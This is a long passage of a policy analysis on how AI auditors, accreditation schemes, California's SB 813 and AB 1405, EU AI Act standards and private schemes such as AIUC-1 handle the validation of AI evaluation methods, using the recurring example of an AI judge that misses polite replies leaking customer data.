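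To validate the AI judge, for example, a laboratory could plant replies that disclose another customer's address and count how many the judge catches. If the judge catches all of 59 planted leaks, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of leaks of that kind, because a judge with a lower catch rate would get through all 59 less than 5% of the time:

**0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048**

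The laboratory would also compare the judge's marks with human marks, and repeat the work after replacing the judge with a newer model. These checks are quite cheap and would expose a judge that passes any polite reply.

But an AI auditor may never have to meet this requirement. Accreditation is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it, and neither New York City nor Illinois does. An auditor that wants accreditation can apply as a management-system certifier, which doesn't test the AI and so has no tests to validate. It can instead describe its work as inspection, for which the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 requires only that non-standard methods be appropriate and fully documented. The 200-prompt test might well meet those conditions.

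Even a laboratory can limit how much validation it has to do. For a standard method, it only needs to verify that it can perform the method properly. ISO/IEC 17025 recommends methods from standards bodies, reputable technical organisations and scientific journals, so a laboratory could argue that a published AI benchmark qualifies, whether or not anyone has shown what the benchmark measures. How standards bodies choose their methods is therefore important. A laboratory might also define the intended use so narrowly that validation becomes trivial. For example, a method intended only to report the share of 200 replies that an AI judge accepts is easy to validate, but the vendor could later use the result to market its product as "safe".

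Product certification is the most promising of these routes for a buyer. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier that does its own testing must meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, and its certificate concerns the product rather than the company. The certificate's usefulness depends heavily on who writes the requirements for the product.

Accreditation assessors can also miss the same problems as the people they assess, because they usually come from the same field. By 2014 most publicly funded US crime laboratories were accredited, and many compared bullets and cartridge cases for the police. In 2016, PCAST still found too few suitable studies of how often firearms examiners were wrong. A clause requiring validation "as extensive as is necessary" works only if the assessor sets a high standard for what is necessary, and AI evaluators have not yet agreed on one.

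### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard for which companies can get an accredited certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system under the standard.

To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks and the effects of its AI systems on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it omits. The certifier first reviews the company's documents and readiness, then examines whether the management system works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

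One control requires the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, but lets it choose the measures. Suppose the agent's vendor has a policy of releasing any version that scores at least 90 on the 200 prompts. The certifier can confirm that staff ran the test, recorded a 94 and got a manager's approval. The vendor earns its certificate even though the AI judge still passes polite replies that leak addresses.

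The certificate still has some value because a vendor with a working management system has somebody in charge of complaints. When customers report leaks, that vendor is more likely to trace the problem to the judge and fix the test. The certificate is much stronger evidence that the vendor will respond to known problems than that it will have few problems.

The accreditation rules recognise this limit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a company to put the certifier's mark on a product, or to use it in any way that people might take as proof that the product conforms. This rule is harder to apply to chatbots than to boxed goods, because a vendor that sells its agent through its website can display the mark next to the product's description. A careful buyer would ask for the certificate's scope, which may cover only one department, and for the list of controls that the vendor left out.

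Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement. It adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. An auditor who understands AI judges is more likely to ask how the vendor knows that its judge works, which could improve audits considerably. But the standard does not require certifiers to test the model, so a certifier could meet every requirement without sending the agent a message.

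### California's designated experts

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the voluntary title of independent verification organisation (IVO), and AB 1405 requires a wider group of auditors to register with the state.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designation. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, an applicant must submit its qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, along with any documents the agency needs to verify the application. State officials will therefore see which tests an IVO plans to run before they designate it.

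The law does not clearly require officials to ask whether those tests work. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risks and identify the metrics behind its assessments, whether it has enough technical experts, whether it is independent, and how it handles conflicts of interest. An applicant could accurately list the 200-prompt test and the AI judge and do well on all four. Officials could verify the application's accuracy by confirming that the applicant uses this method.

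The four considerations are a minimum, so the agency could add a fifth and demand validation evidence for each method on the list. It will take advice from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers may later choose and pay IVOs, which gives those companies an interest in how much an IVO must prove.

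SB 813 lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. An auditor paid this way still has a reason to please the client, as the audits in Gujarat showed. An earlier draft listed by CalMatters was stricter, defining an IVO as free of any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the assessed party. The enacted law bars operational and management dependence but drops the word "financial". Instead, the agency must consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment, which is much harder to check than the IVO's accounts.

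Earlier drafts also focused more on evaluation methods. In the 2025 versions, California's attorney general would have designated private certifiers after considering the "viability and rigor" of their methods. The attorney general could have revoked a designation if new technology made those methods obsolete, or if a certified system caused significant harm. The enacted law lists neither as a ground for removing an IVO, although officials might use the law's references to competence and appropriate standards to act against outdated methods.

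In exchange, that stricter scheme offered developers much more legal protection. At first, certification would have been a defence to liability for injuries and property damage. An amendment reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*, an analysis for legislators, called the arrangement an "immunity shield" and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Under the law as enacted, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. That seems the right weight when the law retains so little scrutiny of audit methods, because a presumption would have made plaintiffs overcome certificates that nobody had shown to mean anything.

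In the summer of 2026, before the final vote, legislators also cut a proposed commission, two tiers of standards and pilot programmes from SB 813. In the version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a seven-member commission would have written one tier of standards for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. The commission could also have run voluntary pilots to evaluate how effective the standards were. The pilots are the biggest loss, because they could have shown whether an auditor who followed a standard would find the faults it was meant to catch.

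### How AB 1405 lost its validation documents

AB 1405 will reach many more auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. As in SB 813, the term covers only audits tied to compliance with state law, so an assessor who certifies a chatbot as "safe" for marketing, without mentioning any California law, may not need to register.

The bill began in February 2025 as a modest disclosure measure. Auditors would have had to describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to assess whether their audits followed accepted industry practice. In July 2025 a Senate committee added a requirement for "documentation substantiating" any claims an auditor made about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. The agency would have published these documents with the rest of the auditor's information, so for a short time the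 bill contained something close to a public validation requirement.

AB 1405 stalled for a year. Senators rewrote much of it on 25 August 2026, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. Both houses passed the new text five days later.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of accuracy, reliability or validity | Documentation substantiating them | A description of their basis |
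| Audit procedures | Enough detail for a third party to assess them against industry standards | References to any standards the auditor applies |
| Trade secrets in this material | No redaction clause | The auditor may make "reasonable" redactions |
| Audits covered | Those that a state statute requires | Any audit of controls needed for compliance with state law |
| Limits of the audit | No specific statement | The report must describe them |
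| Auditing one's own work | No specific ban | Banned |
| Taking a job with the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned while taking part in the audit |

The change in the first row matters most for pseudo-rigour. To substantiate a claim that its AI judge is "highly accurate", an assessor would have needed something like the planted-leak study. If it only has to describe the basis for the claim, it could write "our protocol reflects expert consensus and extensive industry experience". That may be true, but it doesn't show how many leaks the judge misses. An auditor can also avoid the requirement by making no claims about accuracy, a loophole that was already in the 2025 version.

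Neither house voted on the stronger wording. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, before the Senate committee added the clause, and the full Senate voted only after the amendment had weakened the clause. Before the Assembly's final vote, an analysis for its members listed the Senate's main changes as the delay to 2029, the exemption for accountants and the agency's new investigative powers, but did not mention the evidence that auditors must provide.

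The trade-secret clause weakens disclosure further. Prompts can be a legitimate secret, since a vendor that knows them can train its agent to pass. Publishing how often the judge misses a leak doesn't help anyone cheat, but the law doesn't distinguish error rates from prompts, so an auditor might try to redact both. SB 813 has a better rule for the annual reports that IVOs must file. An IVO must describe and justify any redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original report for five years. AB 1405 has no equivalent rule for the procedures that auditors file.

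Some of the August changes strengthened the bill. The definition now covers voluntary audits as well as mandatory ones. Auditors may not assess work that they designed or carried out for the client, a conflict that had worried Schellman's chief executive. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not punish employees who report violations. This protection is important because inspectors at Theranos found the worst problems only after insiders told them where to look.

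The limitations statement is another gain. An auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the available evidence or access. If the vendor refused to hand over real customer messages, the auditor has to say so in the report. It is less clear that an auditor must disclose that nobody has validated the test, since the auditor may not think of this as a gap. The report goes to the company under audit, which has no duty under AB 1405 to show it to anyone else, so a shop owner deciding whether to buy the agent may see the certificate and never learn of the limitations.

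### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements for report contents and independence if they follow their profession's own rules. Their reports must still cover the subjects the law requires. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

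There is a decent case for exempting accountants from separate rules for AI auditors. They already have enforceable rules on independence and a board that can take away their licence, while other AI auditors have nothing comparable. Making a firm follow two overlapping rulebooks would add cost without much benefit. However, an accountancy licence is poor evidence that somebody can tell whether an AI judge marks correctly. Accountants' professional rules require competence for each engagement, so a responsible firm would hire specialists or decline the work. But in the first audits under the Digital Services Act, large accounting firms handled procedural questions well and struggled with how the algorithms behaved.

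The exemption doesn't cover the information auditors file when they register. An accounting firm must describe the basis for any validity claims, just as a two-person testing company must.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a more demanding process for admitting assessors. A company that wants to become an assessor, or "notified body", applies to a national authority and specifies the kinds of AI system it wants to assess. It normally attaches an accreditation certificate, though it can submit other evidence of competence instead. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant holds accreditation and two months if it doesn't. The Commission can later investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt.

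A notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, carry liability insurance and employ enough experts to judge any work it subcontracts. Providers usually choose and pay their notified body, so they still have an incentive to look for a lenient one.

The Act regulates the assessment itself more strongly than California's laws do. When a notified body examines a high-risk system's technical documentation, it can demand more evidence or tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the training and test data and, as a last resort, to the model. An assessor with these powers could replace the vendor's 200 polite prompts with real disputes. But the Act doesn't define an "adequate" test, and most high-risk systems never go to a notified body because providers may assess their own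 systems.

### Britain's roadmap and credentials for individuals

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the British government compared certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance companies. It judged professional certification the most promising first step because the other two depend on technical standards that are still immature. The government planned to bring together professional bodies and other interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics, and then a framework of the skills that auditors need. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, due to open to applicants in spring 2026.

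The roadmap created no licence or register, so it doesn't require British companies to get permission to sell AI audits. Waiting leaves buyers unprotected for longer, but it avoids giving official standing to methods that may turn out to be useless. Paying for research into better methods is a sensible use of the delay. £11 million is not much for a whole field, but it would cover many studies of the size needed to plant leaks and count how many a judge finds.

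Several organisations already offer credentials to individuals. In 2025 ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, introduced one in AI auditing for people who already hold certain audit qualifications. A written exam can show that a person knows the relevant laws, common sources of bias and how to plan an audit, but not that they would find a fault in a real system. Nobody can write a sound answer key for exam questions about methods that the field hasn't validated.

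A practical exam would be more informative. Examiners could plant ten faults in an AI agent and pass anyone who finds at least eight. An auditor who finds 90% of such faults on average would pass about 93% of the time, and one who finds 60% would pass about 17% of the time, assuming the faults are equally hard and independent. Given three attempts with new faults each time, the weaker auditor would pass at least once about 42% of the time, so examiners should limit retakes or publish the number of attempts.

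Such an exam would also partly test the method, because an auditor who relied on the polite-reply judge would miss the planted leaks. But it could only include faults the examiners had thought of.

### Whether to register auditors before there are standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have certified expertise, owe a duty of confidentiality, follow clear standards and face legal consequences for misconduct. At a hearing in July 2025, the Chamber's Laura Bennett warned that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *Committee advances bill to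 register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

Too much trust in the register might do more harm than distrust, since buyers made suspicious by bad audits would at least ask questions. AB 1405 makes excessive trust more likely than it needed to be. Auditors must display their registration number clearly on all advertising for covered audits, but the notice that California does not endorse them goes on the agency's website. Someone who sees "California registered AI auditor no. 412" in an advertisement has no particular reason to look for that notice. The privacy seals that Benjamin Edelman studied show the risk, since sites that displayed them were more likely than others to be untrustworthy.

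The Chamber objected to a register because there were no standards, but it also opposed the commission that would have written some under SB 813. It argued that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that established standards organisations can draw on thousands of experts. BSA, a trade group for business-software companies, also wanted California to rely on international standards and accreditation. These are reasonable arguments about who should write standards, but international committees can take years, and companies will keep buying audits in the meantime.

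Supporters of AB 1405 thought registration would help the field mature. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the advocacy group Oakland Privacy argued that companies facing new duties to assess their AI will need somewhere to look for qualified auditors. TechEquity Action, another supporter, expected the law to help document and improve industry practice. Some supporters were businesses with a stake in the result. BABL AI, whose founder testified for the bill, and A-LIGN both sell AI audits, and Anthropic may one day need one.

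The best argument for registering auditors early comes from NTIA, in a passage the same analysis quotes. Where evaluators can't yet rely on agreed standards, NTIA wanted them to "show their work so that they too are subject to evaluation". On this view, a register is most useful before standards exist, because outside researchers can read the auditors' methods and find faults, as they did when New York's bias audits were published. If every registered auditor published their procedures and evidence, researchers could do the same for the whole field, and standards committees would have something to work from.

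This argument fits the July 2025 version of AB 1405 better than the one that became law, because researchers can't evaluate work they see only as a general description with the details removed. The enacted register will still help people find out who is selling audits, which standards those auditors claim to follow and where to send a complaint. None of that requires validated methods, so the Chamber's objection has less force against the register than against the number in the advertisements.

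Registration fees could keep small auditors out of the market and so protect large firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that the scheme, as it then stood, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of administration. If 100 registered auditors split the full cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily absorb that, but a small testing company with four clients would have to add at least $12,500 to the price of each audit. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general taxation, or the agency could base fees on revenue.

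The agency has until 2029 to set up the register, and the law lets it adopt any reasonably necessary regulations. It could require every advertisement to show the no-endorsement notice beside the registration number. It could also decide that error rates and validation results do not count as trade secrets. Each auditor's entry could include a line for studies of whether its methods work, marked "none" if there aren't any. Auditors might challenge a rule requiring such studies, because legislators removed that requirement from the bill. A line that only records whether an auditor has submitted any would be easier to defend, and buyers could read it in a few seconds.

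## How standards bodies decide which methods are acceptable

An auditor can make a test respectable by getting it into a standard, even if no studies support it. Accredited laboratories, too, may then use the test without checking that it works, so how committees choose methods matters a lot.

### Drafting and voting at ISO and IEC

SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Its members are countries, represented by their national standards bodies. A member typically proposes a new standard, then the participating members vote on whether to start work, and they promise to send experts. Those experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the result, form a working group and write the text. The committee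 comments on drafts until it considers one ready for a wider vote.

According to ISO, a draft passes that vote if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 30 participating countries and 10 others vote, with no abstentions, the draft needs at least 20 yes votes from the 30 and can receive no more than 10 no votes from all 40. National bodies then usually have two months for a final yes-or-no vote.

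An expert can object at any of these stages if they suspect, for example, that an AI judge passes polite replies even when they leak customers' addresses, and a good working group will listen. The drafting rules also refer committees to general principles of validation. But the voting procedure doesn't require anyone outside the working group to test the method on cases with known answers and publish the error rate. Countries can approve a method because its description is clear and their companies want a standard.

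### The European route

JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, develops European standards for the AI Act. The European Commission first requests standards on particular requirements of the Act. Experts draft them, and national standards bodies then comment and vote on the drafts in a public Enquiry. A second vote, the Formal Vote, normally follows before publication.

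The European Commission can influence the standards JTC 21 writes but can't vote on them. In its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. They advise on the law but don't draft. After publication, officials assess each standard against a checklist. If they approve it, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

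One item on the checklist comes close to a validity requirement. It requires tests to be "reproducible and appropriate" and to allow people to demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Assessors enforce this, and CEN-CENELEC (2026) listed noncompliance among the main reasons standards in all fields failed assessment between January 2024 and November 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* also requires drafters to write objectively verifiable requirements and test methods.

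A test can be objectively verifiable without being valid. For example, any two laboratories could check the requirement "The AI judge must accept at least 180 of 200 replies", and they would probably agree on the result. Whether the test is valid depends on how assessors interpret "appropriate". None of the criteria the Commission describes requires running the test on a system with known faults.

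The Commission has rejected a standard on substance, ruling that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management requirement because the standard and the Act differ on the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems with their scope, their structure and the level of detail in their technical requirements. These reviews show that officials can tell when a text doesn't fit the law, but an invalid test may still fit the law's wording.

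Outside researchers could help, but they see little before the Enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that ongoing projects are confidential. The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied, citing a committee questionnaire, that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. It acknowledged that it has no official statistics, and the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations.

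In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published on 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful. She still urged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness. For test methods, the working group's evidence that the test works would be the most useful thing to publish. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, but publishing a table of error rates would be unlikely to do so.

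### How legal credit changes a weak test

A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still challenge this. A company may choose another way to comply, but must then show that its approach is good enough.

Suppose 40 companies sell hiring software and use five different robustness tests, with eight companies using each. One test can't detect software that rejects applicants with a career gap, but the other four can, so at most eight companies get misleading results. If the Commission cites a standard containing the flawed test, all 40 companies have a reason to switch to it. A company that kept a better test would pay extra, get no additional legal credit and perhaps discover a fault it had to fix. Researchers would also lose the chance to compare results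 from different tests, which could have exposed the flaw.

The effect could be worse for biometric systems, because their providers do not need a notified body if they fully apply the harmonised standards. Citing a weak test could also remove the outside assessor who might have noticed the weakness.

According to the European Commission's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist*, the Commission should identify a standard's shortcomings before citing it and can cite the standard with a notice about them. It could use such a notice to withhold legal credit from one test method while accepting the rest of the standard. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. An outside researcher who finds that a test doesn't work can't object formally and would have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to do so.

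### Which AI Act standards exist

As of the latest official update, on 21 October 2026, the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard for the AI Act. The rest were still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps current. Portail Qualité's data sheet lists the subjects of the drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN".

| Standard | Subject | Status in late October 2026 |
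|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229, three parts | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
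| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |
| General-purpose models | None yet | The Commission has not requested any |

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Since then, companies that follow it have been presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but their systems are not presumed to be accurate or robust. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which declared in July that "This standard changes everything", overstated its effect.

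CEN and CENELEC were first due to finish the whole set of standards by April 2025. The second deadline was August 2025 according to the Parliament, but August 2026 according to slides from the Council of the EU. They missed it on either date. Legislators then postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason for the postponement.

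CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. If the Enquiry vote on a draft is positive and the committee skips the Formal Vote, it will deal with comments from the Enquiry in the next version. An expert could therefore show during the Enquiry that a test doesn't work and still see it published. It helps that JTC 21 will start preparing the next version straight after publication, but companies could get legal credit from the flawed version in the meantime.

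### Process, test-method and performance standards

An invalid test can go unnoticed more easily under some types of standard than others. A process standard prescribes what an organisation must do, such as keep a risk register. A test-method standard prescribes how to measure something, and a performance standard sets a level that a product must reach.

| Kind | AI example | How an invalid test could get through |
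|---|---|---|
| Process | prEN 18228, on risk management | The company picks the test, and the auditor checks that staff ran it |
| Test method | ISO/IEC 24029, on assessing the robustness of neural networks | Many companies use the same flawed method, but outsiders can read and criticise it |
| Performance | The FIDO Alliance's limit on how often face and fingerprint matchers accept the wrong person | A product reaches the required number on an unsuitable test |

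Invalid tests are hardest to detect under process standards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a process for estimating risks, controlling them and monitoring whether the controls work. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. As under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor of the customer-service agent could choose its own 200 prompts to test against those criteria. The standard's reviewers would not see this test because it would not be in the standard.

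The level a performance standard requires means little without a sound test method, even though this kind of standard looks the strictest. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies ways of logging in, allows a biometric matcher to accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that a matcher meets this limit, a tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match. A tester who compared only people of very different ages and appearance could get that result with a poor matcher. FIDO can set a meaningful level because a false match has a clear definition and testers know each person's identity. An AI standard that required a "safety score" of 90 would lack both advantages.

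A test-method standard is therefore the best place to require validation, because the method is written down and people outside the company can try it. All three kinds of standard could refer to it.

### NIST and AI Verify

The US standards agency NIST has tried to influence methods before committees settle on them. In 2025 it started a "zero drafts" project, in which its staff use public comments to write a preliminary text and then hand it to a standards committee. One subject is how to test and evaluate AI. This lets people who don't sell audits write the first version of what evidence a test needs, although the committee can change it.

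In January 2026 NIST published draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. They cover choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A NIST report the following month distinguished a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its less certain accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. NIST's practices are voluntary and do not require a particular benchmark, so they would be easier to update than a law that named one. But an assessor could follow them and still lack evidence that the score predicts harm once the model is in use.

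Singapore has gone further in trying out methods. In 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a voluntary programme that combines process checks against 11 principles with software for testing fairness, robustness and explainability. The programme sets no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe. The original software suits conventional models, such as those that score loan applications. The AI Verify Foundation later added a separate toolkit for language models.

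In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The organisers concluded that suitable test data is rarely available ready-made and that AI judges need to be checked carefully against human judgments. Standards bodies should gather practical lessons like these before they write a standard, because they show which testing steps go wrong on real products. The pilot doesn't provide error rates for a standard method. To measure those, several of the firms would have to test the same system with the same planted faults and compare what they found.

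### AIUC-1 and the accountants

Private companies can write standards faster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to a press release from Schellman, which audits companies against the standard, AIUC developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. A consortium of more than 60 security executives and leaders from large companies supports it. AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, so it profits if more companies want certificates.

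The Cloud Security Alliance argues that agents need their own standard because their actions can be hard to reverse and their behaviour changes with context and available tools, so a single static assessment isn't enough. That is a good reason to test agents often. Sensiba, another audit firm, reports that AIUC updates its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter in response to new research, capabilities and incidents. It adds that AIUC-1 "operationalizes" ISO/IEC 42001 and laws such as the EU AI Act. That claim describes a crosswalk, or mapping, between AIUC-1's requirements and theirs, and AIUC-1 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

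Vendors already use the certificates to make large claims. Fieldguide sells AI agents to accounting and advisory firms. After Schellman conducted its certification, Fieldguide (2026) announced that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. It says the certification covers data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. A buyer would still need to know which attacks the testers tried, how many errors they planted or found, and how the agents behave in areas outside the test.

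The joint offering with the American accountants' institute AICPA pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls in areas like security and privacy. Desai, whose firm sells both kinds of work, considers the offering promising but warns that better methods don't guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent.

The offering's quarterly retests can catch an agent that gets worse after an update, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If the AI judge always passes polite replies that leak addresses, every retest will repeat that error. Frequent updates to the standard also make results harder to compare, since a better score in June than in March could come from a safer agent or a changed test. AIUC could tell which by keeping some hidden cases the same each quarter.

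There appears to be no public study of how many known faults AIUC-1 testing finds. AIUC's insurance business could eventually provide better evidence. An insurer learns which agents caused losses, and if it bears those losses itself, it has a financial reason to want tests that predict them. Publishing a comparison of claims from certified and uncertified agents would do more to support the standard than listing more contributors. Suppose 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones led to a claim each year. AIUC would need about 430 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would also have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certificates.

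### Early standards and immature methods

Without a common standard, clients have a lot of control over what auditors examine. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit-software company, calls this process "scope negotiation" in *A new frontier*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy. The vendor's assessment of its own risks helps decide which criteria apply. She expects that if the United States doesn't produce its own standards soon, many narrow criteria for particular industries or technologies will become best practice. On this view, waiting to set a standard doesn't keep immature methods out, because companies adopt them anyway, and buyers can't compare the results.

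This argument strongly supports agreeing early on definitions, reporting and the minimum scope of an audit, but it supports endorsing particular tests much less. Brown explains that ISAE 3000 lets auditors use either "established" criteria, which come from a recognised body, or criteria developed for the engagement. Auditors can presume that established criteria are suitable, but must assess the others more carefully themselves. Most AI criteria are still in the second group. If an untested method were moved into an established standard, auditors would no longer have to check whether it is suitable, and hardly anyone else is checking now.

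A published method is also hard to replace. Companies build software around it, auditors train staff to use it, and customers write it into contracts. ISO normally reviews a standard at least every five years, while a vendor may change the model behind an agent several times a year. The AICPA now faces a similar choice about timing, since KPMG expects upcoming changes to the criteria for SOC 2 reports to address AI.

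Legislators can also investigate before they decide. Virginia's General Assembly passed a law in April 2026 ordering a commission to study whether independent verification organisations are feasible. Brown reports that the commission must consider which metrics of risk exist and how people currently evaluate whether safeguards work.

### A validity clause with an expiry date

A committee could publish a method early and withhold legal credit until somebody has validated it. A clause for a test of whether customer-service agents leak personal data might read:

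Providers may use this method only to estimate how often an agent discloses another customer's data in written English conversations. The method is provisional until the committee publishes a validation record, and results from a provisional method do not support a presumption of conformity. Laboratories with no financial interest in the method must produce the record, using at least three different agents and 100 planted disclosures in each. The record must state how many disclosures the method missed, how many acceptable replies it wrongly flagged, and how the test conversations differ from real ones. The method fails if it misses more than four disclosures in any agent. A provisional method expires on 31 December 2028, but the committee may extend this date once, by six months. A validated method expires two years after its latest record. Providers may use another method that performs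 at least as well on the same cases.

The fourth point would have legal effect in the EU only if the Commission repeated it in a notice when citing the standard. The record would also provide several entries for a vendor's own validity file.

ASTM International, which publishes test methods for materials and many other products, offers a partial precedent by requiring each method to include a statement of its precision and bias. A committee that lacks results from several laboratories can publish a temporary statement, but has to replace it within five years. Precision and bias statements mostly describe whether laboratories agree with one another, so the clause adds planted cases whose answers the organisers know.

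From the first day, the clause lets buyers require every vendor to use the same method and compare the results. This common minimum is lower than supporters of early standards want. The clause prevents vendors from getting legal credit for using an untested method, but some vendors won't pay for a test that earns them no legal credit, and those that need to show compliance before 2029 may have to assemble their own evidence.

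The limit of four misses would exclude bad methods fairly reliably. A method that catches half of the disclosures would have almost no chance of passing. One that catches 90% would pass on a given agent about 2% of the time, and one that catches 97% would pass about 82% of the time. The 97% method would pass on all three agents only about 55% of the time (0.82³). The committee might therefore plant more disclosures to avoid rejecting good methods by chance.

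The expiry date limits how long a bad method can survive, but only if the committee enforces it. European legislators postponed the AI Act's deadlines when the standards were late, and companies that had built their compliance around an expiring method would lobby for a similar delay, so the clause allows only one short extension. If the method expires, the definitions and reporting rules in the rest of the standard would remain, and vendors could still use it to look for faults.

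The clause's value depends on the quality of the planted cases. A laboratory could plant disclosures that any judge would notice, such as a reply that begins "Here is another customer's address". To prevent this, the committee could take cases from real incidents and let critics of the method add their own. Harms that have never happened provide no real incidents, so a test for them might stay provisional until it expired unless the committee narrowed its claim.

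## Catching invalid evaluations once they are in use

Some invalid methods will get past accreditation bodies, registers and standards committees. Suppose one of them is the AI judge that passes polite replies, which was approved because the laboratory that validated it planted only obvious leaks. Suppose also that forty vendors now hold certificates for customer-service agents that scored above 90. People could still discover the fault by reading the reports, testing the auditors, repeating their work or tracking what happens to customers. All of these checks cost money, and vendors and auditors can find ways around most of them.

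### What evaluation reports leave out

Outsiders can't criticise an evaluation method unless someone has described it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for these descriptions, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. On the form, evaluators justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and report on six features.

| Feature | What the evaluator reports | What a reader might learn about the agent's certificate |
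|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | Nobody on the team has worked in data protection |
| Scope | The system, the goal and when the result expires | The result covers one version of the agent |
| Method | The procedure and how to interpret the score | An AI judge marked every reply |
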